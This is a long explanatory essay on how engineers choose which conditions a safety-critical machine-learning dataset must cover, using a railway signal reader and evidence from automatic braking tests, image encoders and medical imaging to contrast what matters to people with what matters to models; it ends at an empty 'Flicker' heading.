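# Choosing dataset features for safety-critical machine learning: what matters to people and what matters to the model

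## The problem, and a railway signal reader as an example

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples. Where a mistake can kill, as on railways or in aviation, its builders have to decide which conditions the examples must include before they collect them. Some of these conditions are obvious, such as day and night or sun and rain, but many are less so. The builders record the required conditions in a dataset specification. Writing one is hard because nobody has a full list of the conditions that will affect the finished system. People have long experience of the conditions that affect people, but it is an open question how much of that experience carries over to a machine.

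In *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification*, Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020) examine the problem using a component that reads the light signals beside railway tracks, as train drivers do today. The component receives one colour image from a camera on the train, with a box marking the signal's position, and estimates the signal's state, such as a single red light. The team, which includes engineers from the French national railway SNCF, chose a camera so that the railway could leave its trackside equipment unchanged. Such equipment lasts a long time. According to Bloomberg's *Century-Old Signals Hold Back Advance of AI Trains in Germany*, nearly a fifth of Deutsche Bahn's interlockings, the installations that keep two trains off the same path, are still mechanical.

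A system that reads railway signals must work in varying weather, and the signals may be damaged or partly hidden. *FRSign* (Harb, Rébéna and colleagues, 2020), which presents a public dataset of French signal images, reports that one type of French signal panel can show up to 18 different states and that a ten-car passenger train at 100 km/h needs about 500 metres to stop. The system therefore has to read the signal from far away. Railway signalling also carries the most demanding of the industry's safety integrity levels, so a component that is right only most of the time is unlikely to be acceptable.

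### Examples in place of written requirements

A learned component is the part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. To make the signal reader, engineers collect images, label each with the correct signal state, and run an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. These labelled images are the training data. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020), a companion document by the same group, reserves two further portions of data. Validation data are used to check progress and choose settings during development, while test data are kept secret until the model is finished and then used to estimate its error rate in service.

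Images from video need special care because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Harb and colleagues offer 105,352 images, but these come from 393 video sequences, or about 268 images per sequence. If near-identical frames end up in both the training data and the test data, the test score will overstate the model's performance. The number of sequences is also a better guide than the number of images to how many kinds of weather or train speeds the dataset contains.

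Data of this kind partly replace the written specification used in ordinary software. *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* (Banks and Ashmore, 2019) starts from the two levels of requirement that safety engineers normally write. High-level requirements state what the software must achieve, and low-level requirements state how, often down to formulae or pseudo-code that a programmer can transcribe. The paper's fictional example is a neural network that takes an unmanned aircraft's accelerations, height and airspeed and classifies it as in the air, on approach, landing or landed. That description is a good high-level requirement. Nobody writes the low-level requirements, because the recorded landings take their place. A smooth touchdown on wet ground can give sensor readings close to those of flight, and if the recordings contain no such touchdown, nothing specifies how the network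 should classify it.

The data replace only part of the written specification. The high-level requirement is still written in words, and the learning algorithm and the structure of the model also shape the result. But even this partial replacement makes completeness harder to judge. An aviation authority can check a navigation database against a plain criterion, such as whether it includes every runway at every airport in France. Picard and colleagues point out that no such criterion exists for images of signals, because the possible images are endless. The dataset can only be a sample, so someone has to specify the ways in which it must vary.

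### What drivers know, and what they may not

Some of those respects follow from the requirements on the whole system. If the signal reader must work day and night, the list has to include light level, with a range. Most do not follow from such explicit requirements. Picard and colleagues remark that the phase of the moon, for example, probably appears in no high-level specification.

So they turn to field experience. Drivers know that the train's speed affects how well they can recognise a signal, and changes in contrast may affect them too. The authors accept that both may matter much less to a learned component than to a human, but still think it "wise and safe" to list both as relevant features. They add that temperature, which nobody expects to affect how a driver reads a signal, may matter a great deal to the algorithm.

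Some of these claims are better supported than others. The one about drivers has support from another study. Cogan, Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating train drivers' performance to inform the development of automatic train operation*, put 43 train drivers in simulators and timed their reactions to coloured cubes on or beside the track. Low contrast lengthened reaction times by 25%. Speed had a larger effect, with drivers reacting faster at higher speeds. They took 136% longer to react at 40 km/h than at 100 km/h, and 29% less time at 160 km/h than at 100 km/h. The cubes appeared 800 metres ahead, which leaves about 72 seconds at 40 km/h and 18 seconds at 160 km/h, so a quicker reaction is not necessarily safer. The study used objects rather than signals, but its results support the view that speed and contrast affect train drivers.

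The paper offers no such backing for its claims about the model. Picard and colleagues do not report training a signal reader or measuring how speed or temperature affects one. Their one-sentence "wise and safe" argument is based on precaution. They also don't explain how temperature would affect the model, though one possible reason is that image sensors grow noisier as they warm up.

The engineers may be unable to measure a feature's relevance when the dataset specification is due, because relevance depends on the feature's effect on the algorithm, which may not exist or have been chosen yet. They need a model to find out which data they need, but they can't get a model without data. The authors suggest refining the specification and the model together. For the first draft of the specification, they rely on experts in the application, the acquisition system and machine learning, and on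 an analysis of everything along the optical path from lamp to sensor that could alter the image.

### Three things called a feature

The word "feature" is confusing here because engineers use it for at least three different things, and train speed can be any of them.

A *coverage feature* is a property of the operating world that must vary across the dataset in a specified way. If speed is a coverage feature, the specification might require images at every speed from a crawl to 160 km/h, with a minimum share in each band. Somebody then has to record how fast the camera was travelling when it took each image. This record is metadata, stored alongside the sample, and the model doesn't need to receive it.

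An *input variable* is a quantity that the model receives when it runs. Speed would be an input variable if engineers connected the train's speedometer to the signal reader. It is not one in Picard and colleagues' design, because the model receives only the image and its box.

A *learned pattern* is a regularity in the inputs that the trained model uses, whether or not a person could name it. Speed can be part of such a pattern even without speedometer data, because a moving camera blurs the image. *Image as an IMU* (Chen, 2025) presents a network that estimates how each part of a single blurred image moved during the exposure and how far away that part lies. A least-squares calculation then gives the camera's velocity. The pixels can therefore contain information about speed, but a signal reader might not learn to use it, since this network was designed specifically to estimate velocity,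 and for fast, violent camera motion.

A signal reader might come to rely on image sharpness because of how trains approach red signals. On French lines, a yellow light typically warns the driver that the next signal is red, and the driver brakes. In recordings of normal running, red signals will therefore tend to appear with slow trains and sharp images. A model that treated sharpness as a hint of red would score well on these recordings, but it would do worse when a train approached a red signal at full speed, where a misreading would be most dangerous. A pattern like this, which predicts the answer in the training data but fails when conditions change, is called a shortcut. This example is hypothetical, but it shows how speed could influence a model's output without being one of its inputs. Adding images of fast approaches to red signals would weaken the link between sharpness and red,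 and requiring such images means treating speed as a coverage feature.

Picard and colleagues propose coverage features only. They want the specification to state how the dataset shall cover train speeds and changes of contrast. In this passage they do not recommend giving the speed to the model, though a reader could easily think so because machine-learning writers often use "feature" to mean an input.

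### Salient to people, relevant to the model

The argument depends on two properties of coverage features, and a feature can have one without the other. A feature is *human-salient* if people doing the task notice it or perform better or worse because of it. It is *model-relevant* if the learned component's output or error rate changes when the feature varies. The table gives a railway example of each combination.

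| | Relevant to the model | Of little or no relevance to the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Salient to people** | A pole or branch hides the lamp. Safe inference: the light reaches neither the driver nor the camera. | Speed of the train. Conjecture, from Picard and colleagues; motion blur could prove it wrong. |
| **Not salient to people** | Rapid pulsing of LED lamps. Harb and colleagues document the effect on video; the effect on a trained model is conjecture. | Phase of the moon. Conjecture: a full moon does brighten the background at night. |

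Only the pulsing lamps are backed by a recorded observation. Most of the panels that Harb and colleagues filmed use LEDs on a supply that pulses 100 times a second. A driver sees a steady light, but a camera with an exposure shorter than one pulse, a hundredth of a second, may capture the lamp in its dark phase, and the light then appears to blink in the video. This confusion is serious in French signalling, where two steady yellow lights side by side mean slow to 30 km/h and the same two lights blinking mean 60 km/h. A component that processes one image at a time may instead misread a lit lamp in its dark phase as off.

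The remedy was to lengthen the exposure to at least one full pulse. This was sensible, but it has two drawbacks. First, a train at 160 km/h travels about 44 centimetres in a hundredth of a second, so the longer exposure allows more motion blur, and speed may matter more to the model than it otherwise would. Second, the resulting images presumably contain little or no false blinking, so a model trained on them would be unprepared for it if the camera in service shortened its exposure in bright sun. Drivers' experience would not have led anyone to expect this problem.

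### The operating conditions and the three documents

Engineers usually write an operational design domain, or ODD, to state the conditions under which a system is designed to work. The term comes from automated road vehicles, and its use on railways has grown since 2020. *A Framework to Define Operational Design Domains for Automated Train Operations* (Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon, 2024) adapts the road standard and adds temperature to its weather conditions, in five bands from below −10 °C to above 35 °C. It also lists the train's own speed as a possible entry. *Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail* (2025), from the German standards body DIN, provides a taxonomy for fully automated trains but no ODD for any particular route.

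Both features that Picard's group argued about can thus be taken from an existing ODD as candidates today, but their presence there does not show that they are model-relevant. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon include temperature because hardware has a permitted operating range and because hot rails deform. Those are good reasons to restrict where and when a train runs, but they do not show whether a warm camera changes the model's reading of a signal.

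Picard and colleagues propose three documents for the dataset itself. The Dataset Definition Standard collects general recommendations for any machine-learning dataset. One is that the acquisition chain (everything between the scene and the stored data, including the lens and compression) should be as close as possible to the one used in service. The Dataset Requirement Specification applies these recommendations to one system and states which features its dataset must cover, and how. The Dataset Verification Plan describes how to check each requirement, for example by comparing the sun's elevation across the images with the specified distribution.

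The appendix of environmental conditions in the published version of the standard reflects its human sources. Cappi and colleagues list "light gradient", a rapid change in brightness, and explain its effect by the reflex of the pupil and possibly by saturation of the retina. A camera has no pupil or retina, although its automatic exposure may lag in a similar way. The same table has no row for train speed or camera temperature. Cappi and colleagues call the list partial and mention temperature elsewhere in the document, so this is not a serious failing. But it shows how easily people listing conditions for a machine can end up listing conditions for a driver, even when they have warned of the difference.

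Engineers have to write the verification plan before anyone collects the data, because a check may need metadata that training does not. For the public French dataset, for example, Harb and colleagues list the date and time, the camera and the lens among the recorded facts, but not train speed, weather or temperature. An engineer who later decided that the images must cover a range of speeds could not use the listed metadata to check whether they did.

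## Evidence that people and models respond to different features

Most of the railway examples so far are conjectures, because testing them would require a trained signal reader. Researchers in other fields have run comparable tests on existing systems. Some tested whether clothing that makes pedestrians easier for drivers to see also helps automatic braking. Others found that image models pick up the type of camera, the strength of file compression or the individual scanner, which people looking at the same picture tend to overlook.

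### Reflective clothing and automatic braking

Reflective clothing makes pedestrians easier for drivers to see at night. Reflective strips on the limbs and joints also help drivers recognise a pedestrian, because the strips move in the pattern of a person walking. Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested whether reflective clothing also helps automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when it detects an imminent collision. Their study, *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers.

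Test drivers drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h (25 mph) towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road at night. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, or black clothes with either a reflective running jacket or reflective strips. The light level at the crossing was 0, 10 or 20 lux, the last of which is the level US federal guidance recommends. The averages below, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), are for low-beam headlights and show the reduction in speed before impact, so 100% means the car stopped in time.

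| Car and street lighting | Black clothes | White clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester, all levels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% at 10 lux, otherwise 100% |

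The Honda and the Mazda never slowed for the dummy with strips, even under lighting where the Mazda slowed by 84% for the dummy in plain black clothes. The Honda did not respond to the jacket either. The Mazda did better with the jacket than with black clothes at the two lower light levels, but worse at 20 lux. White clothing helped the Honda a great deal once there was some street light, as one would expect it to help a human driver. The Subaru hit the dummy in only one of its 53 runs.

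These averages come from at most three runs per condition from each side of the road. Kidd and Spivey stopped early when the outcome was clear and did no significance tests. The Honda's fall from 95% to 62% for white clothing under brighter light may therefore be due to chance, and they conclude there is no evidence that extra street lighting made braking worse. The result for the strips is harder to dismiss, because neither car slowed for them in any run at any light level.

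The American Automobile Association's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports tests of four newer cars. At night, on low beams and without street lighting, each car made five runs at 40 km/h towards a dummy in ordinary clothes, then five more with the dummy in the fluorescent and reflective shirt and trousers that American road workers wear. The 2024 Honda Accord avoided the dummy in two of the five runs with ordinary clothes. With high-visibility clothes, it hit the dummy every time, without warning the driver or braking. The 2025 Chevrolet Malibu avoided three collisions with high-visibility clothes and one with ordinary clothes, while the Tesla Model 3 avoided five and four. The Toyota Camry avoided all ten. By day, the high-visibility clothes did not worsen any car's performance.

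In total, the cars avoided 12 of 20 collisions with ordinary clothes and 13 of 20 with high-visibility clothes. High-visibility clothes may have disabled one system and improved another, but an engineer who saw only the totals would conclude that clothing hardly matters. Five runs with each type of clothing are too few to establish the effect on any single car. The Accord responded in three runs with ordinary clothes and in none with high-visibility clothes. If clothing made no difference, all three responses would occur in the ordinary-clothes runs about one time in twelve. The Accord's result is more credible because another Honda had failed to respond to reflective clothing in the IIHS tests.

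Both organisations tested whole braking systems, so their results don't show whether a learned component caused the failures. All three cars in the IIHS tests had at least one forward camera, and two also had radar. Braking systems usually also include software, some of it written by hand, that decides when a detection is certain enough to act on. Kidd and Spivey do not know why the strips caused problems. They suggest that the system may have registered strips on black cloth as separate segments rather than a complete human form, and they leave open whether the hardware or the detection algorithms were at fault.

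The manufacturers may also have designed for too narrow a range of clothing. In the standard IIHS test the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers, and the CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the night version. Kidd and Spivey think test mannequins with a fixed appearance may encourage narrow design. Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive research, makes a similar complaint in Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’* (2025), saying that carmakers do very well on the standard tests but performance drops outside them. None of the three had access to the manufacturers' training data, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

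Human experience would have led someone writing a dataset specification to include pedestrians' clothing, which did affect several of the systems. But it would also have suggested that a person in reflective clothing is an easy case that needs few examples, which was badly wrong for the two Hondas. Clothing made almost no measurable difference for the Subaru and the Toyota, although a car that already stops every time has no room to improve. A feature can therefore matter to one model and not to another that does the same job.

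### Patterns that people overlook

Models can also use patterns that people don't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues showed this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered photographs very slightly so that a trained network misclassified each one, then relabelled each photograph with the wrong class the network had chosen. To a person, the new dataset looks full of mistakes, such as an obvious dog labelled "cat". Yet a new network trained on it classified ordinary, correctly labelled photographs far better than chance. The alterations must have contained patterns that help identify cats in ordinary photographs, even though no person would notice them.

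People sometimes see the pattern a model uses but give it less weight. Geirhos and colleagues, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), made pictures with the shape of one object and the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly identified the pictures by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, mostly classified them by texture. But Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, found that an ImageNet network does represent basic shapes such as round, boxy and tubular. Its answers may depend on them less than a person's would.

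The camera is the more practical worry for a signal reader. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 visual encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other software to use. Developers often use one ready-made without changing it. The team processed photographs with different amounts of JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing, then trained a simple classifier to recover the settings from the encoder's numbers alone. With encoders trained to match pictures to captions, such as OpenAI's CLIP, the classifier could identify each of these settings more than 80% of the time. Guessing would be right 17% of the time for compression, which had six levels, and 33% for sharpening and resizing.

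Traces of the camera itself were fainter. The team collected 356,459 photographs from the website Flickr, along with the settings each camera had recorded. The classifier had to identify which of nine manufacturers made the camera. The team blanked out the central 95% of each image so that the classifier could not rely on the subject, for example if owners of one brand photographed more birds. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time. The classifier was right more than 20% of the time with every caption-trained encoder, and more than 30% with some.

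An encoder may hold such information without it affecting any decision, so Ramos and colleagues also tested whether it affects recognition. They classified each photograph by finding the training photographs with the most similar encodings. Accuracy dropped considerably for some encoders when the test photograph had the same compression as training photographs of the wrong class. It stayed close to normal when they spread the compression levels at random across the training photographs, so the harm came mainly from the association between compression and class.

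A further experiment used 730 objects and scenes, each photographed once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find the other photograph of the same subject in a collection. One encoder was nearly perfect when the rest of the collection came from the same type of camera as the correct match, but it scored below 85% when the rest came from the same type as the given photograph. It sometimes ranked a different scene taken with a similar camera above the same scene taken with the other type.

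Ramos and colleagues describe many of these variations as imperceptible. That is plausible for the choice of resizing method, but less so for heavy JPEG compression, which can leave visible blocks. Still, few people would label a dog as a cat because of either. The effect varied widely between encoders and was weakest in self-supervised ones, which learn without labels from images whose colours and geometry are randomly distorted. When the team trained a caption-matching model with similar distortions, its encodings held less information about processing and camera.

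Suppose a railway films most of its red signals in a depot with one camera, and its other signals on the line with a different camera. A signal-reading model whose encoder is sensitive to differences between cameras could learn to associate the first camera with red. Train drivers could not warn the engineers about this, because they have never had to read a signal through either camera.

### Scanners and laboratories in medical images

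Similar associations arise in medicine when one hospital or machine scans more of the sick patients than another. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) compares four photoacoustic scanners of the same make and model. Photoacoustic imaging is a young technique in which laser pulses make tissue emit sound that ultrasonic sensors record. The scanners differed in laser energy and sensor noise, and some had broken or mistimed sensors.

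The patient images came from two of the scanners. Bender and colleagues first corrected the visible faults, for example by filling in data missing from broken sensors. A network could still identify perfectly which scanner had produced an image. They then gave it patches of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, it scored 0.98 with images at several wavelengths of light and 0.74 with one wavelength.

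To test whether a diagnostic model would use this information, the team trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs. They varied how strongly the scanner correlated with the diagnosis in the training data. With no correlation, the networks did about equally well on both scanners. With a moderate correlation (−0.5), they did well on test data that had the same correlation, but their performance fell sharply as the correlation in the test data weakened or reversed. With a perfect correlation, they diagnosed by the scanner alone. The researchers set these correlations themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how often models rely on the scanner in hospitals.

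Pathology, in which doctors examine thin, stained slices of tissue, provides evidence from models already in circulation. Each laboratory's stains and scanners make its slides look slightly different. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports tests of ten foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks that developers adapt to particular tasks. All ten strongly encoded the medical centre that a slide came from. Their encodings revealed the centre more accurately than the type of cancer, and *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) gives the accuracy for the centre as 93–99% for all but one of the models. This also affected diagnosis. When a classifier built on one of these models named the wrong cancer, the error could be traced to slides of other cancers from the same centre.

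Pathologists can see that one slide is pinker than another, but they have learned to disregard the difference. Experts seldom list what they have learned to ignore, so an engineer who asked them which conditions matter might never hear about the stain. People seem unable to perceive some other signals in medical images at all. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites an experiment in which models predicted patients' race from several kinds of medical image, although experts could not perceive any sign of race in them.

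*Extending TotalSegmentator* (2026) presents a network that estimates the scanner's manufacturer and X-ray tube voltage from CT scans, so that archives can fill in missing metadata. Its developers trained it for that task, so, like the network that estimates a camera's speed from blur, it does not prove that other models use the information. Evidence of actual use can vary between tasks. *Mask of Truth* describes a study in which researchers hid parts of medical images from networks and measured how the networks' scores changed. They found strong evidence of shortcuts for chest X-rays and none for glaucoma in photographs of the eye, though they warn that shortcuts may just be harder to detect there.

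### Whether the gap is closing

Much of this evidence concerns particular weaknesses that better models might not have. If models came to respond to the same features as people, human experience would be a better guide to what affects them. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested whether models do, using an odd-one-out task in which a person or a model picks which of three pictures is least like the other two. From many such choices, researchers can work out which properties make two pictures count as similar.

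Mahner and colleagues compared 4.7 million human choices, covering 1,854 objects, with 20 million choices from VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. They reduced each set to about 70 underlying properties and had raters label them. Most of the human properties concerned what a thing is or what it is for, such as food or technology. Far more of the network's properties concerned appearance, such as round, green or stringy, or mixed appearance with meaning. The human and network patterns of similarity had an overall correlation of 0.55.

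People and VGG-16 often made the same choice for different reasons. One of the network's properties looked like "animal", but some animals scored very low on it while cages and wire mesh scored high, presumably because they often appear in photographs of animals. This should trouble a safety engineer more than the modest correlation, because a test that counts only right answers would not reveal it. VGG-16 is a very old network, but four others also tended to rely on appearance. The tendency was weaker in CLIP, which learned from captions.

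Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, found that a model's agreement with human judgments depended much more on its training data and training objective than on its size and architecture, which had essentially no effect.

Two years later, an overlapping team changed how models were trained. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) first adjusted one large vision model until it imitated human odd-one-out choices. They then used it to generate artificial judgments for a large number of photographs and trained other models on those judgments. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the work's publication in *Nature* that November.

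The team tested the models on three kinds of new human judgments. For pictures from broadly different categories, ordinary models agreed with the majority of people 36–57% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. After the extra training, they agreed 66–69% of the time, slightly above the 62% rate at which people agreed with one another. The gains were smaller for pictures within a single category. When two of the three pictures belonged to the same class, many ordinary models already did about as well as people. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded, performed about as well as the better ordinary vision models and clearly worse than the retrained ones.

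The retrained models were also more robust. Their accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them. Narrowing the gap between models and people can therefore have practical benefits. But judgments about whether a lizard is more like a dog or a fern contain no direct information about cameras, compression or motion blur, so a model could match people's judgments about objects and still depend on which lens was used.

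The evidence from pathology is more direct, because researchers there have continued to measure sensitivity to the scanner and the stain. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* summarises a comparison of 20 models in which those with more training data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.69), but none was fully robust. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (July 2026) scores individual images as well as averages. All the encoders of small image tiles that it covers, including those that did well on average, had some images for which the laboratory's influence outweighed that of the biology.

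*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026) proposes a remedy, which is to train the model to give similar encodings to images of the same piece of tissue made with different scanners and stains. This can reduce the problem only because somebody already suspected that the scanner and the stain were affecting the model and collected matching images. For a railway camera, the equivalent would be to film the same signal at the same moment through different lenses or at different compression settings.

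### How far human experience can guide the list

None of these studies measures how often human intuition fails. Researchers look for surprising failures and are more likely to publish them, so counting published cases would exaggerate the rate. People and models also have trouble with many of the same conditions. Darkness makes driving harder for people, and in the AAA tests with ordinary clothes the four cars avoided 18 of 20 collisions by day and 12 of 20 at night. A condition that troubles people is therefore a sensible candidate for the dataset, but human experience cannot establish the size of its effect on the model, or even the direction, as the results with reflective strips showed.

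It is much riskier to leave a feature out because no driver has mentioned it. Drivers encounter fog and are affected by it, so it would be informative if none of them mentioned it. But they don't see the track in compressed images, so their failure to mention JPEG compression is no evidence that the model is unaffected by it. The same is true of sensor noise, lens changes and the pulsing of LED lamps, which people do not notice.

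Engineers cannot solve this problem just by listing more features. Four engineers at the car supplier Bosch consider it practically impossible to determine all the properties of the world that matter to a driving system (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024, *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*). They recommend recording in many different real situations, not only on a test track or in simulation, so that the data also vary in ways nobody thought to specify.

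## Drawing up the list of candidate features

Engineers can look for candidate features by asking people who know the task, or by following the light from the lamp to the stored pixels and asking at each point what could change the image. People who know the task can point out graffiti on signals and road traffic lights that resemble railway ones. Following the light reveals things that nobody in a driver's cab would notice, such as a lens that drifts out of focus as it cools. Each method finds features that the other misses, so a project needs both. A long list does little harm at this stage, because the features on it are only candidates.

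### Asking people

Picard and colleagues divide the work among three experts. The application expert knows how trains run in practice, what the rules require and what happens if the system misreads a signal. Their main duty is to make sure the data represent real operation. The acquisition expert knows the camera and the rest of the acquisition chain, including which disturbances can reach the image and how compression affects it. The machine-learning expert is responsible for the size of the dataset and the consistency of its labels, and keeps neighbouring video frames from being split between the training and test data.

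A project can easily leave out the acquisition expert by buying a standard camera or downloading somebody else's images. Picard and colleagues call this common but bad practice.

The railway appendix of the Dataset Definition Standard is an example of what such experts produce. Cappi and colleagues list fog, heat haze, rain, snow, the position of the sun relative to the train, and stray light from cars, lasers and track works. They also list graffiti, broken signals, and whether a signal is on a pole or a gantry. Their list of things that can hide a signal includes bridges, passing trains, birds, pollen, plastic bags and flying tarpaulins. Few engineers would think of tarpaulins without help from someone who knows the line. The appendix includes dirt on the windscreen but not the optical quality of the glass, which drivers look through without noticing.

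Incident records add cases too rare for most drivers to have seen. But records of signals that people misread have the same bias as drivers' own experience, because they too show what misleads people. Records from automated systems are better evidence where they exist. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay et al., 2022) mentions several crashes in which Tesla cars misclassified emergency vehicles, which few drivers would call hard to see.

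### What should and should not make a difference

Engineers who ask experts only which conditions make the task harder will hear about fog and glare, but less about the clues that experts rely on without thinking or the surroundings they ignore. To find these too, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, ask experts to sort the contents of an image into four tiers, which they call concepts. Their system finds the runway in pictures from a camera on the nose of a landing aircraft.

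| Tier | Role in recognising a runway | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | If one is missing, the object is not a runway | Four-sided shape, clear edge, main markings |
| Secondary | Supports the decision but may be absent | Control tower, parallel taxiways, parked aircraft, tyre marks |
| Tertiary | Should make no difference | Colour of the vegetation, nearby buildings, mountains, water |
| Quaternary | Shows that the object is something else | Cars, a central barrier and traffic signs, which indicate a motorway |

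The dataset has to meet a different requirement for each tier. Tyre marks help people find a runway, whether or not they are aware of it, but some runways have few. The model must therefore work without them, so the dataset needs runways with and without tyre marks. Vegetation and buildings must vary enough that no particular landscape correlates with the presence of a runway. For the motorway concepts, the dataset needs pictures of motorways so that the model learns to reject them.

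The tiers also depend on distance. From a few kilometres away, the stripes at the start of the runway are too small to see, and the runway may look much like a straight stretch of motorway. Up close, the stripes and the runway number become the best evidence that it is a runway. Engineers therefore have to ask their experts about each range of distances separately.

For a railway signal, the colour and position of the lit lamps would be primary features, the pole secondary, and the trees behind it tertiary. A car's rear lights or a road traffic light would be quaternary. These lights could cause errors even in a model that is given a box around the signal, if they appear inside the box.

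The tiers describe how people think recognition ought to work, but a model may work differently. Cappi and colleagues mention that a model might use the texture of the runway surface, which people can hardly see. They derive the quaternary concepts from a model's false detections, by asking what would have shown that the object was not a runway. Listing these concepts therefore requires a trained model, or at least a good guess about what one will mistake for a runway.

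### Searching text for what experts forget

Experts can also overlook whole kinds of object. In *CADE*, Barzamini and Rahimi (2022) propose finding the missing kinds by searching text. Starting from the word "pedestrian", their program collected words that often occur near it in Google's collection of books and related words from online dictionaries, 358 terms in all. The program then looked up each term in encyclopedias and on the web, gathered 51,963 documents, and grouped these into 452 topics by similarity of meaning.

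Barzamini and Rahimi then ran an object detector over three well-known collections of street images and searched the topics for the objects it found. They found no match in any of the three collections for 48% of the pedestrian topics. The missing topics included wheelchairs and walking disabilities, and one they interpret as people reading while they walk.

The 48% is a poor measure of how incomplete the datasets are. One missing topic contained the words "stochastic", "Brownian", "Markov" and "diffusion". Barzamini and Rahimi take it to mean pedestrians who walk unpredictably, but the words come from the mathematics of random walks. The topic about distracted walkers contained "Pulitzer" and "novel". The detector could recognise only the kinds of object in its own training data, and Barzamini and Rahimi accept that some topics may be missing for this reason. Five doctoral students judged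 72% of the pedestrian terms relevant to their topics, but this doesn't show that the topics matter for safety.

The method is more useful as a prompt for a human reviewer, who can quickly dismiss irrelevant suggestions such as random walks and may have overlooked relevant ones such as wheelchairs. But it can only find features that people have written about, and hardly anyone writes about sensor noise in connection with pedestrians.

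### From the lamp to the stored pixel

The signal reader's only input is an image, so a condition in the world can affect its answer only by changing the image. Picard and colleagues therefore propose examining the whole optical path, from the light source to the sensor, along with the mechanical links that hold the two ends in place. The camera is mounted on the train, which runs on a track laid on the same ground where the signal stands. When the track banks in a curve, the train leans and the signal looks tilted in the image. The table applies this method to the signal reader. Its last column is based on judgement rather than a survey of drivers.

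| Part of the path | What can change there | Would a driver mention it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Dirt, fading, rapid pulsing | Dirt and fading, but not pulsing |
| Air | Mist, rain, heat haze | Yes |
| Windscreen, if the camera is behind one | Dirt, raindrops, slight distortion by the glass | Dirt and drops, but not distortion |
| Lens | Loss of focus with temperature | No |
| Sensor | Exposure time, noise, ageing | No |
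| Processing and storage | Sharpening, resizing, compression | No |
| Mounting | Vibration, tilt, small errors in position | Vibration, perhaps |

An engineer who works through the path from memory will still skip things. Chemical engineers address this problem with a procedure called a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues adapted to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*. They divide a vision system into seven locations: the light sources, the medium the light crosses, single objects, groups of objects, the observer's optics and mechanics, the observer's electronics, and the algorithm. Each location has its own parameters, which for the medium include its transparency and the particles in it.

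The analysts then combine every parameter with each of 17 guide words, which name ways a parameter can differ from what one expects. Seven of them, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", are standard in any HAZOP, and Zendel and colleagues added five for space and five for time. For a signal reader, "less" transparency suggests mist, and transparency that varies irregularly in space suggests drifting patches of it. Many combinations suggest nothing, but the analysts must consider each one before dismissing it.

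Zendel and colleagues illustrate the guide word "temporal periodic" with a light flickering at 50 Hz. They published this example in 2015, five years before the French signal dataset with its pulsing lamps. A railway engineer who used their checklist would have read about the problem before filming anything.

The 52 parameters and 17 guide words make 884 combinations, some of which produced several entries. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, nine experts worked on the analysis for a year. The full published checklist has 1,470 entries (Zendel, 2023, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*). To test whether the entries describe real difficulties, Zendel's team marked places in three sets of test images where a listed hazard occurred. Six algorithms that estimate depth from pairs of images did worse there than on average. These algorithms were hand-written, so the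 result supports the checklist as a guide to difficult images but does not show which entries affect a trained network.

No dataset could cover all 1,470 conditions, and most projects would not need one that did. Zendel recommends that experts go through the list with one task in mind, rewrite each entry that applies and drop the rest. Hu and colleagues kept 954 entries as safety-related changes to an image. They removed entries about the algorithm, the number of observers, and time, the last because altering a single image cannot reproduce a change over time.

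That filter suited their purpose, which was to alter images artificially and require models to tolerate any change that people tolerate. Reusing it for a signal reader would be a mistake. It would presumably exclude flicker, because flicker is a change over time, but flicker can make a lit lamp look dark in a single image.

### Flicker

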